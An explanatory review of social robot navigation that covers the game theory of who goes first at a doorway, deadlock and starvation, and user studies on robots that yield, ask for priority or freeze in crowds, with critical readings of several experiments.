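# Robots that give way and robots that take the initiative: human preferences, goal conflicts and deadlock

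## When giving way works and when it blocks everyone

Delivery robots, self-driving cars and other machines that move among people often need the same space as someone else at the same time. In the simplest case, a robot and a person reach opposite sides of a doorway that is wide enough for only one of them, so one has to wait. Research on how robots should behave in such encounters is called social navigation, and much of it concerns whether the robot should wait or move first.

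The robot at the door is an embodied agent, meaning a robot, vehicle or simulated body that acts in a space where it can obstruct others. It has a goal conflict with the person because they cannot both pursue their goals as planned at the same time. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of navigation in tight places, defines conflict more strictly. Under its definition, two agents are in conflict only if every path one would prefer collides with every path the other would prefer, and for more than an instant. So a robot with a second door that suits it equally well has no conflict, however close it passes to the person.

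Deference means letting the other party's goal or movement come first, whether by waiting, yielding or following. Proactivity means acting on a prediction of what others will do or need, before being asked or forced to. In the door example, these are separate questions rather than opposite ends of one scale, but it helps to start with a simplified version in which the only options are to go and to wait.

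### The doorway as a game

Suppose a robot and a person each choose once whether to go or wait, at the same moment and without any signal. Going first is worth 3 to either of them, and going second is worth 2 because of the short delay. If both wait, neither gets through and each gets 0. If both go, they collide and each gets −10. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. The robot's designers would set its values. The table lists the robot's payoff first.

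| | Person goes | Person waits |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes | −10, −10 | 3, 2 |
| Robot waits | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

Two parties who meet at a door are in a situation closely related to Chicken, the game in which two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In the usual version of Chicken, both drivers are fine if both swerve, but if both parties wait at the door, neither gets through.

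A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would do better by changing only its own choice. The doorway game has two in which neither player chooses at random. In one, the robot goes and the person waits. Neither has reason to change, because the robot's payoff would drop from 3 to 0 if it waited too, and the person's would drop from 2 to −10 if they went too. The same is true when the person goes and the robot waits. Either outcome is fine, but the table gives no basis for choosing between them, because both players face the same payoffs.

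If nothing distinguishes the two players, the only equilibrium that treats them alike is for both to choose at random whether to go or wait. Let p be the probability that the other player goes. Going yields 3 with probability 1 − p and −10 with probability p, which averages 3 − 13p. Waiting yields 2p on average. A player has reason to randomize only if going and waiting have the same average value, so 3 − 13p = 2p, and p = 0.2.

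Each party therefore goes one time in five. Both wait in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of rounds, exactly one goes in 32%, and they collide in 4%. The expected payoff is 0.4 each. Under any right-of-way rule that both know, one party gets 3 and the other gets 2. The party that always goes second might feel unfairly treated, but it gets five times what it would expect without the rule. If they used a coin toss that both could see to decide who goes first, each would get 2.5 on average.

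Stalemates become more common when a collision is worse for both parties. If a crash is scored at −100 instead of −10, each party goes only one time in 35. Collisions almost never happen, but both parties wait in 94% of rounds.

Real encounters do not end after one round, of course. If the two kept drawing with the original odds until somebody moved, they would need just under three rounds on average, and one encounter in nine would end in a collision. (Strictly, the odds would shift once the players knew they had another try coming.)

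### Deadlock, starvation and oscillation

A robot that always waits does not cause deadlock by itself. The person's best reply is to go, which earns them 3 instead of 0, and the robot then follows for 2. This one-sided deference works because the person keeps moving, as in the simulated door crossings of *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024). There, the planner gives the robot more of the effort than the person, and at a doorway that fits only one, the robot keeps backing up until the way is free.

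In a deadlock, each party waits for another, and none can proceed without outside help or a change of policy. Robots that share a cautious policy can reach this state on their own. In *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025), robots that had learned to navigate by trial and error met at a doorway 1.5 metres wide and got stuck in a reciprocal "yield-stall". Traffic resumed when a second program selected a few of them and coordinated their passage. Planners that stall in corridors have a similar problem.

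The word "deadlock" comes from computing, where it has a narrower meaning. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025), a dissertation on warehouse robots, defines it as a state in which processes wait endlessly for resources that other processes in the same state occupy. The dissertation uses four conditions that Coffman and colleagues set out in 1971, and a jammed doorway meets all of them: only one party fits at a time, each keeps the floor it stands on while it waits for more, nobody can take that floor by force, and each waits for floor the other occupies. In a polite standoff, the doorway is empty and neither party is in the other's way, but each waits for the other to move. A robot jammed in the doorway against a person has to back out, whereas a polite standoff ends when either party goes first.

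"Endlessly" is also hard to observe. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Zinage and colleagues, 2023) instead counts a robot as deadlocked if it has not reached its goal and its controller has commanded no motion for a set time, typically a few seconds. A robot that stops for longer than that to let another pass would also count as deadlocked.

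Starvation occurs when others keep proceeding and the party that gives way never gets its turn. It can happen when only one party is waiting, since a steady stream of people is enough to cause it. If a robot needs five clear seconds to get through a door and someone arrives every four seconds, it never goes, even though every person behaves reasonably and traffic through the door flows normally. With random arrivals, the average wait is finite but rises steeply as people arrive more often. At an average of one person every two seconds, the robot waits about 17 seconds on average, and at one person per second it waits about 142. (The mean wait for a gap of T seconds, when people arrive at random at a rate of q per second, is (e^(qT) − qT − 1)/q.) Starvation is one of several problems for robots that stop in crowds.

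People may also learn to keep the stream going. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) argues that pedestrians soon discover they can push in front of a vehicle that always yields, and proposes a small threat to deter them. Its controller, Sequential Chicken, replays a game much like the doorway's at every step of the approach, with pedestrian and vehicle each picking slow or fast. The chance that a player has yielded rises as the gap closes but never reaches certainty, so the pedestrian cannot count on the vehicle to yield. Once one picks slow while the other picks fast, the order is settled and both continue at full speed. The model has no stop action, which keeps it solvable and also rules out permanent mutual waiting by construction.

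Soni and Fox tried the controller on 27 volunteers, who each made 20 crossings in front of a real vehicle. Safety rules limited the vehicle to 0.2 metres a second, so the volunteers had to match its pace by taking small steps from tile to tile. Pedestrians eventually won 57% of the contested states, and their yielding followed the model's curve closely. However, in the best fit a crash was only as bad as losing 3 seconds, compared with 100 seconds in the vehicle's own settings. Few people would rate a real crash that low, so the volunteers may have been avoiding an uncomfortably close pass and not a crash. They also knew that a person on board could cut the motors, and the three emergency stops all involved people who said they were testing this. The trial therefore supports the shape of the model's curve better than its assumption about how bad a crash is. Because every volunteer faced the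 same game-playing controller, the trial also does not show how much an always-yielding vehicle would have lost.

In oscillation, unlike deadlock, agents keep moving but repeat matching moves that leave the conflict unresolved, as when two walkers keep stepping to the same side. In Robohub's *The pedestrian experiment* (2018), the Bristol roboticist Alan Winfield describes two simulated robots that each run an internal simulation of their possible next moves before choosing one. When they headed towards each other, they mostly passed easily, but they oscillated in 10% to 20% of trials. In one of these trials, neither got past until its fifth turn, and Winfield's group had not worked out what ended the oscillation. Müller describes a similar case in a warehouse, where two storage machines head for the same shelf, each retreats on detecting the other, and the cycle repeats. He classes this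 as livelock, the wider term for agents that stay active without making progress.

### What breaks the tie

Symmetry causes both the standoff and the dance. Two agents with the same information and incentives apply the same policy, so they make the same move. Symmetry breaking is anything that makes two similar agents choose different roles, such as a rule, a signal, chance or an early commitment.

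When two people's paths cross, they seem to settle early who will give way. *There are three kinds of pedestrian* (Jarrett, 2016) reports experiments in which Alexander Knorr and colleagues had pairs of volunteers walk the crossing diagonals of a room without communicating. In the first experiment, with 20 people, about a quarter usually gave way and another quarter usually went first. Personality, age, gender, height and weight did not predict which. In a second, larger experiment, the walker who ended up in front tended to make the first change of heading and speed, which was too small to prevent a collision. The other walker apparently noticed, waited, and then adjusted enough to prevent it.

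Robots need an explicit substitute, and the 2023 paper by Chandra and colleagues reviews the usual ones. Random nudges work for many agents at once but send them on detours. Fixed conventions, such as a right-hand rule, do better, though many don't extend beyond three agents. First come, first served is easy to program but leads to long waits when several vehicles arrive together, which is when a rule is most needed. Auctions let agents bid for the crossing.

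When agents get stuck in the simulations in *Imagined Potential Games* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the program can pick one at random and have it plan as if the others would always yield. Changing only one agent matters, because if both agents in a stuck pair planned this way, both would try to go instead of both waiting. Early commitment can also prevent deadlock, without a separate program to choose between the agents. The robot in *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers* (2022) starts with no preference between passing left and passing right. As a person gets close, its controller makes that neutral state unstable, so the robot has to settle on a side.

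Setting a clear order does not prevent starvation, because the same party can go first every time. A rule that the robot always yields at a door prevents deadlock, but it can leave the robot waiting there all afternoon. A rule for taking turns helps.

### Four policies at the door

A robot that foresees the tie can slow down or step aside while it is still some way off. This is proactive because the robot acts without being asked, and deferential because it lets the person go first. Acting early also requires a much smaller change in speed. Chandra and colleagues consider two robots of length l that approach a crossing point from the same distance d at nearly the same speed. They show that the speeds must differ by a factor of about 1 + l/d for one robot to clear the point before the other arrives. That factor is 1.1 at ten body lengths, a change the other party might barely notice, and 2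 at one body length, where one of them has to brake hard.

Early yielding of this kind is easy to confuse with passive waiting, in which the robot drives on until it reaches the conflict and then stops. Both let the person go first, but a robot that stops late may block the spot the person needs, and the person may not be able to tell whether it is yielding, computing or broken. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026), a study of emergency evacuations, found that in narrow spaces people rated a robot that hid out of the way above one that froze. Early yielding can still fail because it relies on a forecast, which can be wrong, and because a person who also yields early recreates the standoff.

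A robot that negotiates bases its next move on the other party's response. It might slow a little, then speed up if the person slows too, or it might signal and wait for a reply. In a simple example from the test scenarios in *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022), a robot and a person meet at an intersection, both stop completely, and the person waves the robot on. That ends the deadlock only if the robot can interpret the wave. Negotiation also takes time, and two parties who keep adjusting to each other may repeatedly move into each other's way, as people do in the pavement dance.

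The last of the four policies is claiming priority, or assertive behaviour, in which the robot moves first, asks to go first or holds to its own goal. It is the only policy that gets a robot through a steady stream of people who never offer it a turn. In the doorway game, it leads to the payoffs of 3 and 2 if the other party gives way, but to −10 if both claim priority. A robot can therefore claim priority safely only when it has reason to expect the person to yield and can still stop if the person doesn't. Experiments at real doors have also examined how people feel about a robot that asks them to stand aside.

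## Who goes first at a door: how people judge robots that yield, ask or insist

A lift with room for a person or a robot, but not both, is like the narrow doorway, except that whoever goes second waits much longer. In *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024) studied how people react when a robot claims priority for such a lift. They showed 335 adults first-person videos set in a high-rise building. The viewer is short of time and carrying heavy shopping, and a humanoid delivery robot turns up just after they have called the lift. Anyone who let the robot go first had to wait 30 real seconds at their screen.

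Before each encounter, people read either that the robot was submissive and would give priority to humans, or that it was dominant and would not always do so. The robot then asked to go first, either politely ("Would you please let me go first?") or as a command ("Let me go first!"). In both versions it gave the same reason, that the food would get cold. After people chose whether to let it in, it either took the lift or waited for the next ride. The main experiment did not include robots that were described as dominant but then waited, which left six groups of about 56 people each. Every group had already been through a round in which the robot asked for nothing.

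People accepted the robot less when it gave a command than when it asked politely, and less when it took the lift than when it waited. Both effects are statistically reliable but small. Going by the paper's test statistics, the wording explains about 2% of the variation in acceptance and the robot's choice about 3%. Babel and colleagues had expected politeness to soften people's reaction when a supposedly submissive robot went first, but they found no sign of this. In a pilot with 72 people, a robot that waited when participants expected it to push in scored about the same as one they had expected to wait, though the groups were too small to detect a modest difference.

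The averages also combine people who were willing to let the robot go first with people who wanted the lift themselves. Among those who expected the robot to wait, heard it ask politely and then watched it go in, the willing group gave it an average acceptance score of 0.42 and the other group gave it −1.20. The gap was nearly as wide when the robot gave a command instead of asking. Much of the objection to a pushy robot may therefore come from losing one's turn, although people who refuse a robot the lift may like robots less to begin with.

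### Getting people to agree

The table shows how many people in each group chose to let the robot into the lift first, which is a separate question from whether they liked it.

| What people expected | How the robot asked | What it then did | Let it go first, no request | Let it go first, after the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It waits | Politely | Waited | 38% | 68% |
| It goes first | Politely | Went first | 48% | 83% |
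| It waits | Politely | Went first | 34% | 62% |
| It waits | Command | Waited | 34% | 50% |
| It goes first | Command | Went first | 40% | 65% |
| It waits | Command | Went first | 34% | 56% |

The 83% comes from people who expected a dominant robot and then heard it ask politely. They had watched it take the lift in the earlier round, but they chose before seeing what it did this time, so its behaviour afterwards can't explain the figure. Babel and colleagues conclude that expectations matter more than wording, and suggest that the public may need to stop thinking of robots as inferiors. But some of the 83% may reflect resignation, because someone who believes that the robot will go in regardless gains nothing by contesting the lift. Waiting is likewise the best reply in the doorway game to a player who is sure to go. The lead over the next two groups, at 68% and 65%, could also be due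 to chance.

The researchers also conclude that a polite request is more acceptable than a command but no more effective, because compliance did not differ significantly in any of the three matched comparisons. The claim about effectiveness seems too strong, since each comparison was probably too small to detect a difference. On average, 71% of people gave way to the polite robot and 57% to the commanding one, and combining the three tests gives a p-value of roughly 0.02. Still, the same group's earlier work in virtual reality, with a household robot that needed people to step aside, also found no difference in compliance between ways of asking.

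Making a request seems to help much more than how it is worded. People's willingness to give way rose by 16 to 35 points once the robot asked, though some of that rise could be due to the reason it gave or to the request always coming in the later round. People said they would be even more willing to give way to a human courier who behaved the same way. In the group with the polite robot that waited, the figures were 86% for the courier and 68% for the robot, but people only had to imagine the courier.

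People made all of these choices by clicking on a screen. At a real lift, a person who objects can walk in ahead of the robot or stand in its way, and the robot's size and speed might make them more or less willing to give way.

### When the robot acts for somebody

Most people seem to expect a robot to yield. *The Human Behind the Robot* (Babel, Hock and colleagues, 2024) reviews research in which the majority expect service robots to be submissive. In one survey of 28 people, 79% wanted a household robot to be an assistant and 45% a servant, while fewer than 20% wanted a friend. In field research by the same group, a cleaning robot at a railway station asked passers-by to step aside so it could carry on, and most of them thought this inappropriate. Test designers often share the expectation. In the head-on test in *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies*, participants are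 told beforehand that the robot should yield, so a robot that held its course would fail by definition.

Making a robot wait can also make a person wait, if the robot is carrying that person's medicine or holding their place in a queue. To see whether people take this into account, Babel, Hock and colleagues showed 86 people from a wide range of countries short written descriptions of eleven conflicts, with pictures. For each conflict, participants used a slider from 0 to 100% to show how likely they were to give the machine priority.

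Two of the conflicts came in two versions. The average answer was 29% when an empty self-driving car wanted the same parking space, and 20 points higher when the car was full of passengers. For a telepresence robot at a lift, which lets a distant person see and speak through it, the average answer was 14 points higher when somebody was connected. These effects are medium-sized, about 0.7 and 0.5 standard deviations of the change within each person. However, the versions with visible people always came second, so participants could easily see what had changed and may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

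The paper calls this a bias, since an empty car may be on its way to collect just as many people. That seems a little harsh on the participants, because the car might also be circling to avoid a parking fee, and the driver who wants the space can't tell which.

A robot already standing in a queue for food got the highest score, 83%. People could accept its place without seeing it as an equal, because the order followed "first come, first served". Participants disagreed about a delivery robot at the lift. One wrote, "The robot can wait. I am a human," while another wrote, "It wouldn't be fair to skip the line even if it's just a robot."

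Urgency has a less consistent effect. Babel and colleagues cite experiments in which people were reluctant to help a robot even when its task was more urgent than their own. They also cite a simulation in which people stepped aside for robots on urgent jobs, even though doing so hurt their own performance.

### Showing that the robot is yielding

A robot that has decided to let a person pass still has to make this clear, or the person may wait too. Legibility is the term for how easily an observer can tell an agent's intentions from its behaviour.

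Hetherington, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile Robot Yielding Cues for Human-Robot Spatial Interaction*, compared five ways of yielding at a doorway. A person and a robot approach each other along a wall, and both want to turn into the same door. The robot is a wheeled base 63 centimetres wide with a tall sensor tower, and it always ends up letting the person go first:

- In Stop, it halts abruptly at the edge of the door.
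- In Decelerate, it begins to slow down a metre earlier.
- In Retreat, it halts and then backs up 10 centimetres.
- In Tilt, it halts and turns away from the door.
- In Nudge, it halts and turns twice towards the door, a little like a person gesturing "after you".

The researchers showed videos of all five to 102 people recruited online. Viewers read Retreat correctly 85% of the time, compared with 75% for Stop and for Nudge. On seven-point scales, Retreat scored 0.8 points higher than Stop for ease of understanding and 0.35 points higher for trust. People also found it more comfortable, more likeable and more suitable for a place with pedestrians. The choice of cue explained about 8% of the variation in understanding and 4% in trust, after accounting for differences between viewers. Retreat also scored higher than Nudge on every measure, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

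Slowing down early did no better than stopping abruptly, which casts some doubt on the idea that a small, early change of speed settles who goes first. Hetherington and colleagues suggest that the difference might have been clearer if the robot had braked harder and then spent longer at low speed. Viewers saw only one pattern of braking, and the researchers cite work on self-driving cars in which smooth, early braking helped pedestrians decide sooner.

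The 75% for Stop is also hard to interpret because the robot yielded in all five test videos. A viewer who assumed that robots give way would have scored 100% without understanding any of the cues. The differences between cues are therefore more informative than the percentages.

Backing up is also courteous only if the robot can reverse out of the person's way. In the Hetherington set-up the door was to one side, so reversing left the way clear. In earlier experiments where the person needed to walk through the space behind the robot, the robot moved aside instead. Kaiser and colleagues, whose work Hetherington and colleagues review, found that stopping early and moving aside both made a robot's intention clearer at a narrow passage, but moving aside helped more. Thomas and Vaughan, by contrast, built a robot that accelerated hard towards a doorway to show that it would not yield.

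### From videos to real encounters

People who judge a robot from a video can't feel it bump into them. During one run of the validation protocol, a robot met a person at a blind corner and drove onto their foot. The contact was so slight that an onlooker would hardly have noticed it, but the person strongly agreed that the robot had nearly collided with them and strongly disagreed that it had moved to avoid them. Viewers of a recording might well have judged the encounter smooth.

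*Back-off* (2021), from the Technical University of Munich, tested a similar retreating movement on video and with a real robot. The researchers start from the view that a robot standing still conveys its intention poorly. In the video study, with 167 people at the university and in public places, backing off was the most legible of four ways of moving. Another 78 people then met a real robot at a bottleneck, where it either stopped and waited, backed off a short way or backed off further.

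In the second encounter, people got past the robot more efficiently when it backed off a short way than when it stopped. By the third, whatever the robot did, they lost only about as much time as it takes to notice an object in front of them. So backing off may matter most to people who don't know the robot. A nurse who passes a hospital robot every morning will soon learn that it waits, but many visitors meet it only once or twice.

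People can give way without stopping. In *Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?*, Senft, Satake and Kanda (2020) first recorded 54 crossings in the narrow aisles of a mock shop, each between someone playing a clerk and someone playing a customer. In 99 of the 108 individual movements, the person stepped to one side, kept walking and turned their body as the two passed. The clerk, who was supposed to give the customer priority, usually turned first.

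The researchers then programmed a robot to do the same. It moved aside when a customer came within four metres and turned its body 60 degrees about 1.8 seconds before the customer passed. The aisle was 95 centimetres wide and the robot was 54 centimetres wide, which left the customer roughly 40 centimetres to pass. Each of 23 participants met four versions of the robot, which either turned or faced forward, and either kept moving or stopped to wait.

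People rated the turning robot as warmer and liked it more. The robot was nearly round, so turning freed almost no space, and its value lay almost entirely in what it seemed to express. Some people felt that the robot was watching them, and not everyone enjoyed the attention. People also rated the robot as slightly warmer when it kept moving than when it stopped, but no more likeable. When the robot stopped without turning, one participant appreciated being able to pick up their shopping, while another called the robot "an obstacle". Senft and colleagues point out that a robot that keeps moving could finish its work sooner without bothering people more. But the experiment had only 23 participants, so it could have missed a modest dislike of a robot that keeps moving.

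### A robot that looks submissive

Unlike the studies described so far, *Safe Spot* (Hashimoto, Hagens and colleagues, 2024) varied a robot's posture and gait rather than what it did. The robot was Spot, a four-legged model made by Boston Dynamics, with a mechanical arm that many people take for a head. In its dominant form it trotted on straight legs with the arm raised, and in its submissive form it crept on bent legs with the arm tucked in. Its top speed was half a metre per second in both forms.

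Twenty-one people each walked past the robot 32 times, half of the time head-on in a corridor 1.2 metres wide and half at a crossing. They rated the robot safer when it was submissive (3.5 out of 5) than when it was dominant (3.2). Eleven participants described the dominant robot more negatively, for example as intimidating or rude. One took the opposite view because the submissive robot's crouch resembled that of an animal about to pounce.

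Their movements showed no such difference. They kept about the same distance from both versions, and the difference in how long they took to resolve a head-on encounter fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). People got to the crossing first in 81.5% of trials, which is unsurprising because the robot moved at well below walking pace, and its posture had no detectable effect. In the corridor, it was mostly the people who walked around the robot, even when it looked submissive.

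A humble posture can therefore improve a robot's safety rating while people still do most of the avoiding. Designers who rely on questionnaires alone could easily conclude that the robot gives way when it doesn't. Everyone in the experiment already knew Spot at least from pictures or videos, and those who had met it in person rated it slightly less safe than those who hadn't, so familiarity may not always help.

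### Getting out of the way in an emergency

In the evacuation experiment, *Beyond Collision Avoidance*, people directly ranked different kinds of deference. Fifty-six volunteers played a game in which a fire alarm sent them down a virtual hotel corridor, 30 metres long and 2.2 metres wide, with four robots in it. Each volunteer saw the robots behave in four ways. For half the volunteers, the corridor had niches just large enough for a robot.

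| What the robots did | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Hid in a niche, or pulled over to the wall if there was none | 1.29 |
| Left along the edge of the corridor | 2.25 |
| Froze where they were | 2.91 |
| Took the shortest path, down the middle | 3.55 |

The robots' behaviour explained about 63% of the variation in rank, which is a very large effect. Rankings exaggerate differences, because people have to put the options in order even if they hardly care, but the ratings of obstruction, anxiety and politeness also differed clearly.

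Of the two behaviours ranked in the middle, people preferred the robot that left along the wall to the one that froze, although freezing is more deferential because the robot gives up its own goal entirely. People seem to have wanted floor space, which a robot doesn't necessarily provide by sacrificing its own progress. The last place is harder to interpret. For safety, every robot halved its speed when a person came within 5 metres and stopped at 1.5 metres. A robot on the shortest path could therefore stop in the middle of the corridor, and people may have marked it down for blocking them as much as for seeming selfish.

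The niches gave the robots somewhere to go, but they may also have raised people's expectations. Robots that pulled into them left a minimum gap of 1.66 metres, compared with 0.81 metres when they could only pull over to the wall, and people felt calmer. But when robots drove along the wall past empty niches, people reported more delay than in a corridor without niches, although their own paths and times were no different. The researchers suggest that people expect more of a robot that seems to move with purpose. They didn't measure expectations, and the effect was small.

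### When both sides give way

A polite standoff was unlikely in the evacuation game, because each volunteer was alone with the robots and had every reason to run. Standoffs must have been common in the lift experiment. In two of the groups the robot always waited, and 68% and 50% of the people in those groups had just offered it the lift, so both sides had given way. The video then showed the viewer entering, so nobody had to wait at an open lift with a robot that wouldn't go in.

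A robot that tries to yield could cause a similar standoff by accident. When the robot simply stopped, a quarter of viewers thought the robot should go first. At a real door, those people would presumably have waited for a robot that was waiting for them. Backing up reduced the share to 15%. In *Back-off*, pedestrians faced a real robot that stopped and waited, and they lost little time by the third encounter, which suggests that people who know the robot soon go ahead.

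The standoff in the shop aisle came from the robot's rule of picking a side and keeping to it. Some participants picked the same side and tried to get the robot to move over. It wasn't programmed to change sides, so it stopped in front of them and they had to go around. In the validation protocol's blind-corner test, both parties also stop, but the robot should yield.

In each of these cases, a person, a script or a video ended the wait. None of the experiments included a robot that keeps waiting because a person hesitates, which would be a harder test.

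## Robots that stop in crowds

A robot crossing a busy station hall can stop even though nobody is standing in its way. Trautman and Krause (2010) described this as the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the robot's planner (the program that chooses its path) rejects every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves. Unlike the yielding robot at the door, a frozen robot isn't letting anyone in particular go first. If the crowd keeps flowing around it, the result is starvation. If people also stop to see what the robot will do, the situation can become a deadlock.

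### How separate forecasts fill the floor

Planners that freeze usually forecast where each person will be over the next few seconds, as if the robot were not there, and then look for a path that avoids all the predicted positions. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) calls this "predict-then-act" and reports that nearly every study of robots among people before 2010 used it.

A forecast becomes less certain the further ahead it goes. Suppose, for illustration, that the centre of the robot must stay 0.6 metres from the centre of any person, and that the region where a person might be spreads sideways by 0.4 metres for every second of forecast. Two people walk towards the robot, 3 metres apart, which leaves plenty of room between them. But the forecast regions widen, and the areas the robot must avoid meet 2.25 seconds into the forecast. The forecasts for other people in the crowd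 close the remaining gaps in the same way, so the planner can only send the robot around everybody or stop it. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, call this the "uncertainty explosion".

Better forecasts seem like an obvious way to keep robots from stopping in crowds. Some researchers built more detailed models of how individuals walk, and others had the robot replan more often. One group held the planner's uncertainty at a low value, hoping that new observations would correct any errors as the robot got closer.

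Trautman and Krause argued that even perfect forecasts of each individual would not be enough. In the example, a perfect forecast would keep the 3-metre gap open. But in a dense crowd, people may walk only a metre apart, and the robot needs 1.2 metres to pass between them. If people were spaced on a regular grid, every gap would be too narrow at a density of about 0.7 people per square metre. The planner would then correctly find no free path through a crowd that ignores the robot.

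People get through crowds because others turn a shoulder or shift their path slightly. A planner that forecasts each person separately ignores this cooperation. Fan and colleagues explain that a robot whose planning doesn't account for cooperation will choose a highly evasive route even with exact predictions of where everyone else is heading. The idea of an exact prediction is also odd here, since each person's path partly depends on what the robot does.

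### Predicting everyone together

Trautman and Krause's alternative is to forecast all the paths at once, including the robot's. This is cooperative prediction, a forecast in which others adjust to the agent's own movement instead of moving regardless of it. Let f_R be the robot's future path, f_1 to f_n the paths of n people, and z everything the robot has observed so far. The model is then:

p(f_R, f_1, …, f_n | z) = (1/Z) × ψ(f_R, f_1, …, f_n) × p(f_R | z_R) × p(f_1 | z_1) × … × p(f_n | z_n)

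The terms on the right from p(f_R | z_R) onwards measure how plausible each path is on its own, given where that person or robot has been and where it is probably going. Each term is a Gaussian process, a standard way of assigning probabilities to whole curves. The term ψ (psi) lowers the probability of any set of paths in which two people, or a person and the robot, come too close to each other. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

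The program calculates ψ by multiplying together one factor for every pair of parties at every future moment. For a pair at distance d, the factor is 1 − α × e^(−d/2h²), where h sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the model enforces it. If α is 1 and two parties are in the same spot, the factor is zero, which rules out the whole set of paths. When two parties are far apart, the factor is close to 1 and barely changes ψ.

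The robot looks for the most probable set of paths for itself and the people around it, takes the first step of its own path, observes what people do, and repeats the calculation. This can get a frozen robot moving. For example, a robot facing a 1-metre gap between people could make a long detour while everyone else walks straight on, or it could head for the gap while the people on either side each shift by 10 centimetres. The second set of paths is usually more probable, because small shifts are common and a robot with a goal straight ahead is very unlikely to take a long detour. Trautman and Patel's slides in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory* illustrate this with a robot that sets off towards people who are still too close together for it to pass.

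### The cafeteria experiment

Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested the joint model in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A wheeled robot with a top speed of 0.3 metres per second had to travel 6 metres between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain, among five to thirty customers. Signs at the doors warned customers about the robot, but nobody told them how to behave. Overhead cameras tracked the customers, and each planner received data on only the five people most likely to collide with the robot. The team completed 488 runs in about three months.

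People hardly noticed the robot in its original form, with a laptop on top, in crowds above 0.3 people per square metre. The researchers enlarged it to roughly the size of a human torso, then added a head with a sun hat and a tablet for a face.

An operator stayed within a few metres and stopped the robot if it came within a metre of a person and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. Each stop counted as an unsafe run, so the failure rates below are not collision rates. The last column is recalculated, as explained below the table.

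| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe, adjusted for crowd density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate forecasts, several possible destinations per person | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Joint forecast, one destination per person | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Joint forecast, several possible destinations per person | 108 | 19% | 32% |

Trautman and colleagues conclude that the full joint planner was more than three times as safe as the one with separate forecasts. But the separate planner faced denser crowds, with 46% of its runs in the four densest bands, compared with 19% for the full joint planner. The last column gives the rates both joint planners would have had with the separate planner's mix of crowds, assuming they failed as often in each band as they actually did. This adjustment reduces the full joint planner's advantage from a factor of 3.3 to about 2, which is still large, although some bands contain only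 a few runs.

The simpler joint planner did better than the separate one despite modelling each person more crudely. This supports the claim that modelling the interaction matters more than refining individual forecasts.

The separate planner did not usually freeze on the spot. Unable to find a safe path through the crowd, it tended to creep along the walls, where the robot couldn't steer precisely enough. A fourth planner, which was purely reactive, showed freezing in its plainest form. It drove straight towards the goal and adjusted only its speed. It was always safe, but above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped until the crowd thinned out. The joint planner instead kept the robot turning on the spot in search of an opening, which people could read more easily than a complete stop. (One customer moved along with it to stay in front, and the team called the result the "robot dance".)

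People driving the robot by remote control did better than the planners at every density. The full joint planner was nearly as fast as the human operators in most crowds, but it was unsafe in all five of its runs in the two densest bands. So the paper's claim that the planner performed comparably to human operators near 1 person per square metre holds for speed at best. The paper also rescales density so that 1 means a shoulder-to-shoulder crowd, which makes its figures hard to compare with those from other experiments.

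### Avoiding the place where the robot would freeze

In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) try to keep the robot from being boxed in, without assuming that people will cooperate. Their program uses a depth camera to track the people in front of the robot and predicts where each will be a short time later. It then picks out those who could block its way, mainly people crossing towards its path, people moving more slowly than the robot, and people directly ahead.

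The program draws the smallest convex shape that contains people's predicted positions, like a rubber band stretched around them, and treats it as a potential freezing zone. For a single person, it uses a circle. If the robot is about to enter the zone and would come uncomfortably close to someone, the program calculates two turns. One takes the robot out of the zone while keeping it as near as possible to its goal. The other points it at the nearest person's current position, so that it passes behind them as they move on. The robot makes the smaller turn. This is the early yielding described in the doorway example.

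Frozone's stated limit is 1 person per square metre. In denser crowds, it switches to a collision-avoidance program trained by trial and error. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues accept that no robot can completely avoid freezing unless people cooperate.

In simulation, Frozone reached the goal without a collision in 60% of attempts in a corridor with 15 pedestrians, compared with 40% for the best of three other planners. It had no advantage in the test that reached the limit of 1 person per square metre, where an advantage would have been most useful. Frozone again succeeded in 60% of attempts, while the others succeeded in 60%, 60% and 70%.

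The freezing results look much stronger. When a pedestrian approached head-on and then stopped in front of the robot, Frozone never froze, whether the pedestrian started 3 or 4 metres away. The other three planners froze every time from 3 metres and in 81% to 100% of attempts from 4 metres. These tests show the value of turning early, but they don't measure freezing in a crowd, because they involved one pedestrian in otherwise open space, where a robot that turns early enough can always get round. The real-world trials can't show whether Frozone prevents freezing in crowds either because, as the researchers note, people there generally helped to avoid collisions.

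Frozone works while the robot still has free floor to turn into, and joint prediction is most useful when there is none, so the two methods conflict less than they first appear to.

### Who has to make room

Counting on people to move could shift the work of avoiding collisions from the robot to them, and the joint formula doesn't limit how much. In a simplified version, the robot and one person need some extra distance between them, and each path becomes less likely with the square of its deviation from the forecast. The most probable outcome then splits the movement in proportion to the variance of each forecast. If the person's forecast has twice the standard deviation of the robot's, the person is predicted to make 80% of the adjustment, only because their forecast is less certain. Designers could correct for this, but they would have to decide what a fair share is.

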